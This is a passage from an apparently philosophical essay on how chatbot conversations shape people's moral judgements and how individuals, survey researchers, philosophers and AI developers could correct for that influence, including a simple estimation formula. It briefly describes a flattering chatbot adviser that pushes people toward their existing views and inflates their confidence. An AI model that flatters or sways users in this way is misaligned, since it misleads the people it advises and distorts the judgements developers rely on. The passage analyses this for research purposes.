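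If a debunking argument removes justification only from people who have heard it, as Korman allows, a warning that fails to change people's minds leaves them with the same beliefs but less justification. The woman would do better to look for evidence not selected by the chatbot than to try to feel less sure.

She could ask the chatbot to make the best case for her friend, since people are more likely to have overlooked the points against their own side. The chatbot would produce a persuasive case whether or not the friend was right, so its ability to produce one is no evidence either way, and she should weigh only the points it makes. She should also read the two cases side by side. Landes and colleagues' participants seemed to accept whatever looked good enough, and someone who does that could end up agreeing with whichever case she read last.

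Sinnott-Armstrong's inferential confirmation is a better remedy, provided that the confirming beliefs did not come from the same chat. The woman can't rely on the thought that she spoke out of concern if the chatbot supplied it. She can rely on her long-standing view that a secret belongs to the person who confided it, and on her honest answer to how she would feel if the colleague had spread a secret of hers. The friend's account is the most useful, since it could reveal facts that neither the woman nor the chatbot had.

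### Moral judgements as data

Philosophers test theories against intuitions, survey researchers report what the public thinks is morally wrong, and AI developers ask people how their models should behave. All of them now collect some judgements that chatbots have influenced. Asking people whether a chatbot swayed them won't identify these judgements. It is more promising to ask whether they discussed the question with one, because people can remember a conversation without knowing how it affected their judgement.

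The best protection is a judgement recorded before the conversation. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes a procedure in which participants said whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. This was not a moral task, but a survey could record moral verdicts in the same two steps. If weeks pass between the two verdicts, researchers also need a comparison like Teng and colleagues' chats about neutral topics, because ratings drift over time anyway.

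When there is no earlier answer, researchers can estimate one for the group. Let *m* be the share of people who approve of an act, *e* the share who have consulted a chatbot about it, and *d* the amount by which its advice raises approval among those who consult it. The share who would have approved without chatbots is then:

*m* − *ed*

Suppose that 58% of people approve of reading a partner's messages, half of them have asked a chatbot about it, and its advice raises approval among those who asked by 20 percentage points. Without chatbots, 48% would have approved, which is no longer a majority. The estimate of the advice's effect has to come from experiments with random assignment, since people who consult chatbots may have held different views to begin with. It should also account for how much the effect fades, if at all, between the advice and the survey.

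This correction works for an adviser that pushes everyone in the same direction. A flattering adviser pushes people in opposite directions, so *d* can be close to zero even though the adviser has changed many individual answers and made people more confident in them. Researchers then have to discount each answer, especially its strength. Excluding everyone who has used a chatbot would be a poor alternative, because the people who remain may be unusual in other ways.

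Philosophers already have a partial safeguard. Rini remarks to Marshall that philosophers who recognize a famous thought experiment can just recite their party line. This makes them poor subjects for tests of framing, but many of them published their positions before 2022, and so before language models were widely used. For a new case, a philosopher can write down her verdict before discussing the case with a model.

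Developers have the hardest task, because the public they consult has been talking to their earlier models. They could put each question to two randomly assigned groups, one of which has just discussed it with a model. A difference between the groups would not show which one to believe, since the first group may have learned something. The developers could then give the second group the first group's reasons, without saying that a model suggested them, along with the best opposing reasons. If the second group changes its mind too, the reasons probably explain at least part of the difference. If it doesn't, the developers should give less weight to what the first group said.
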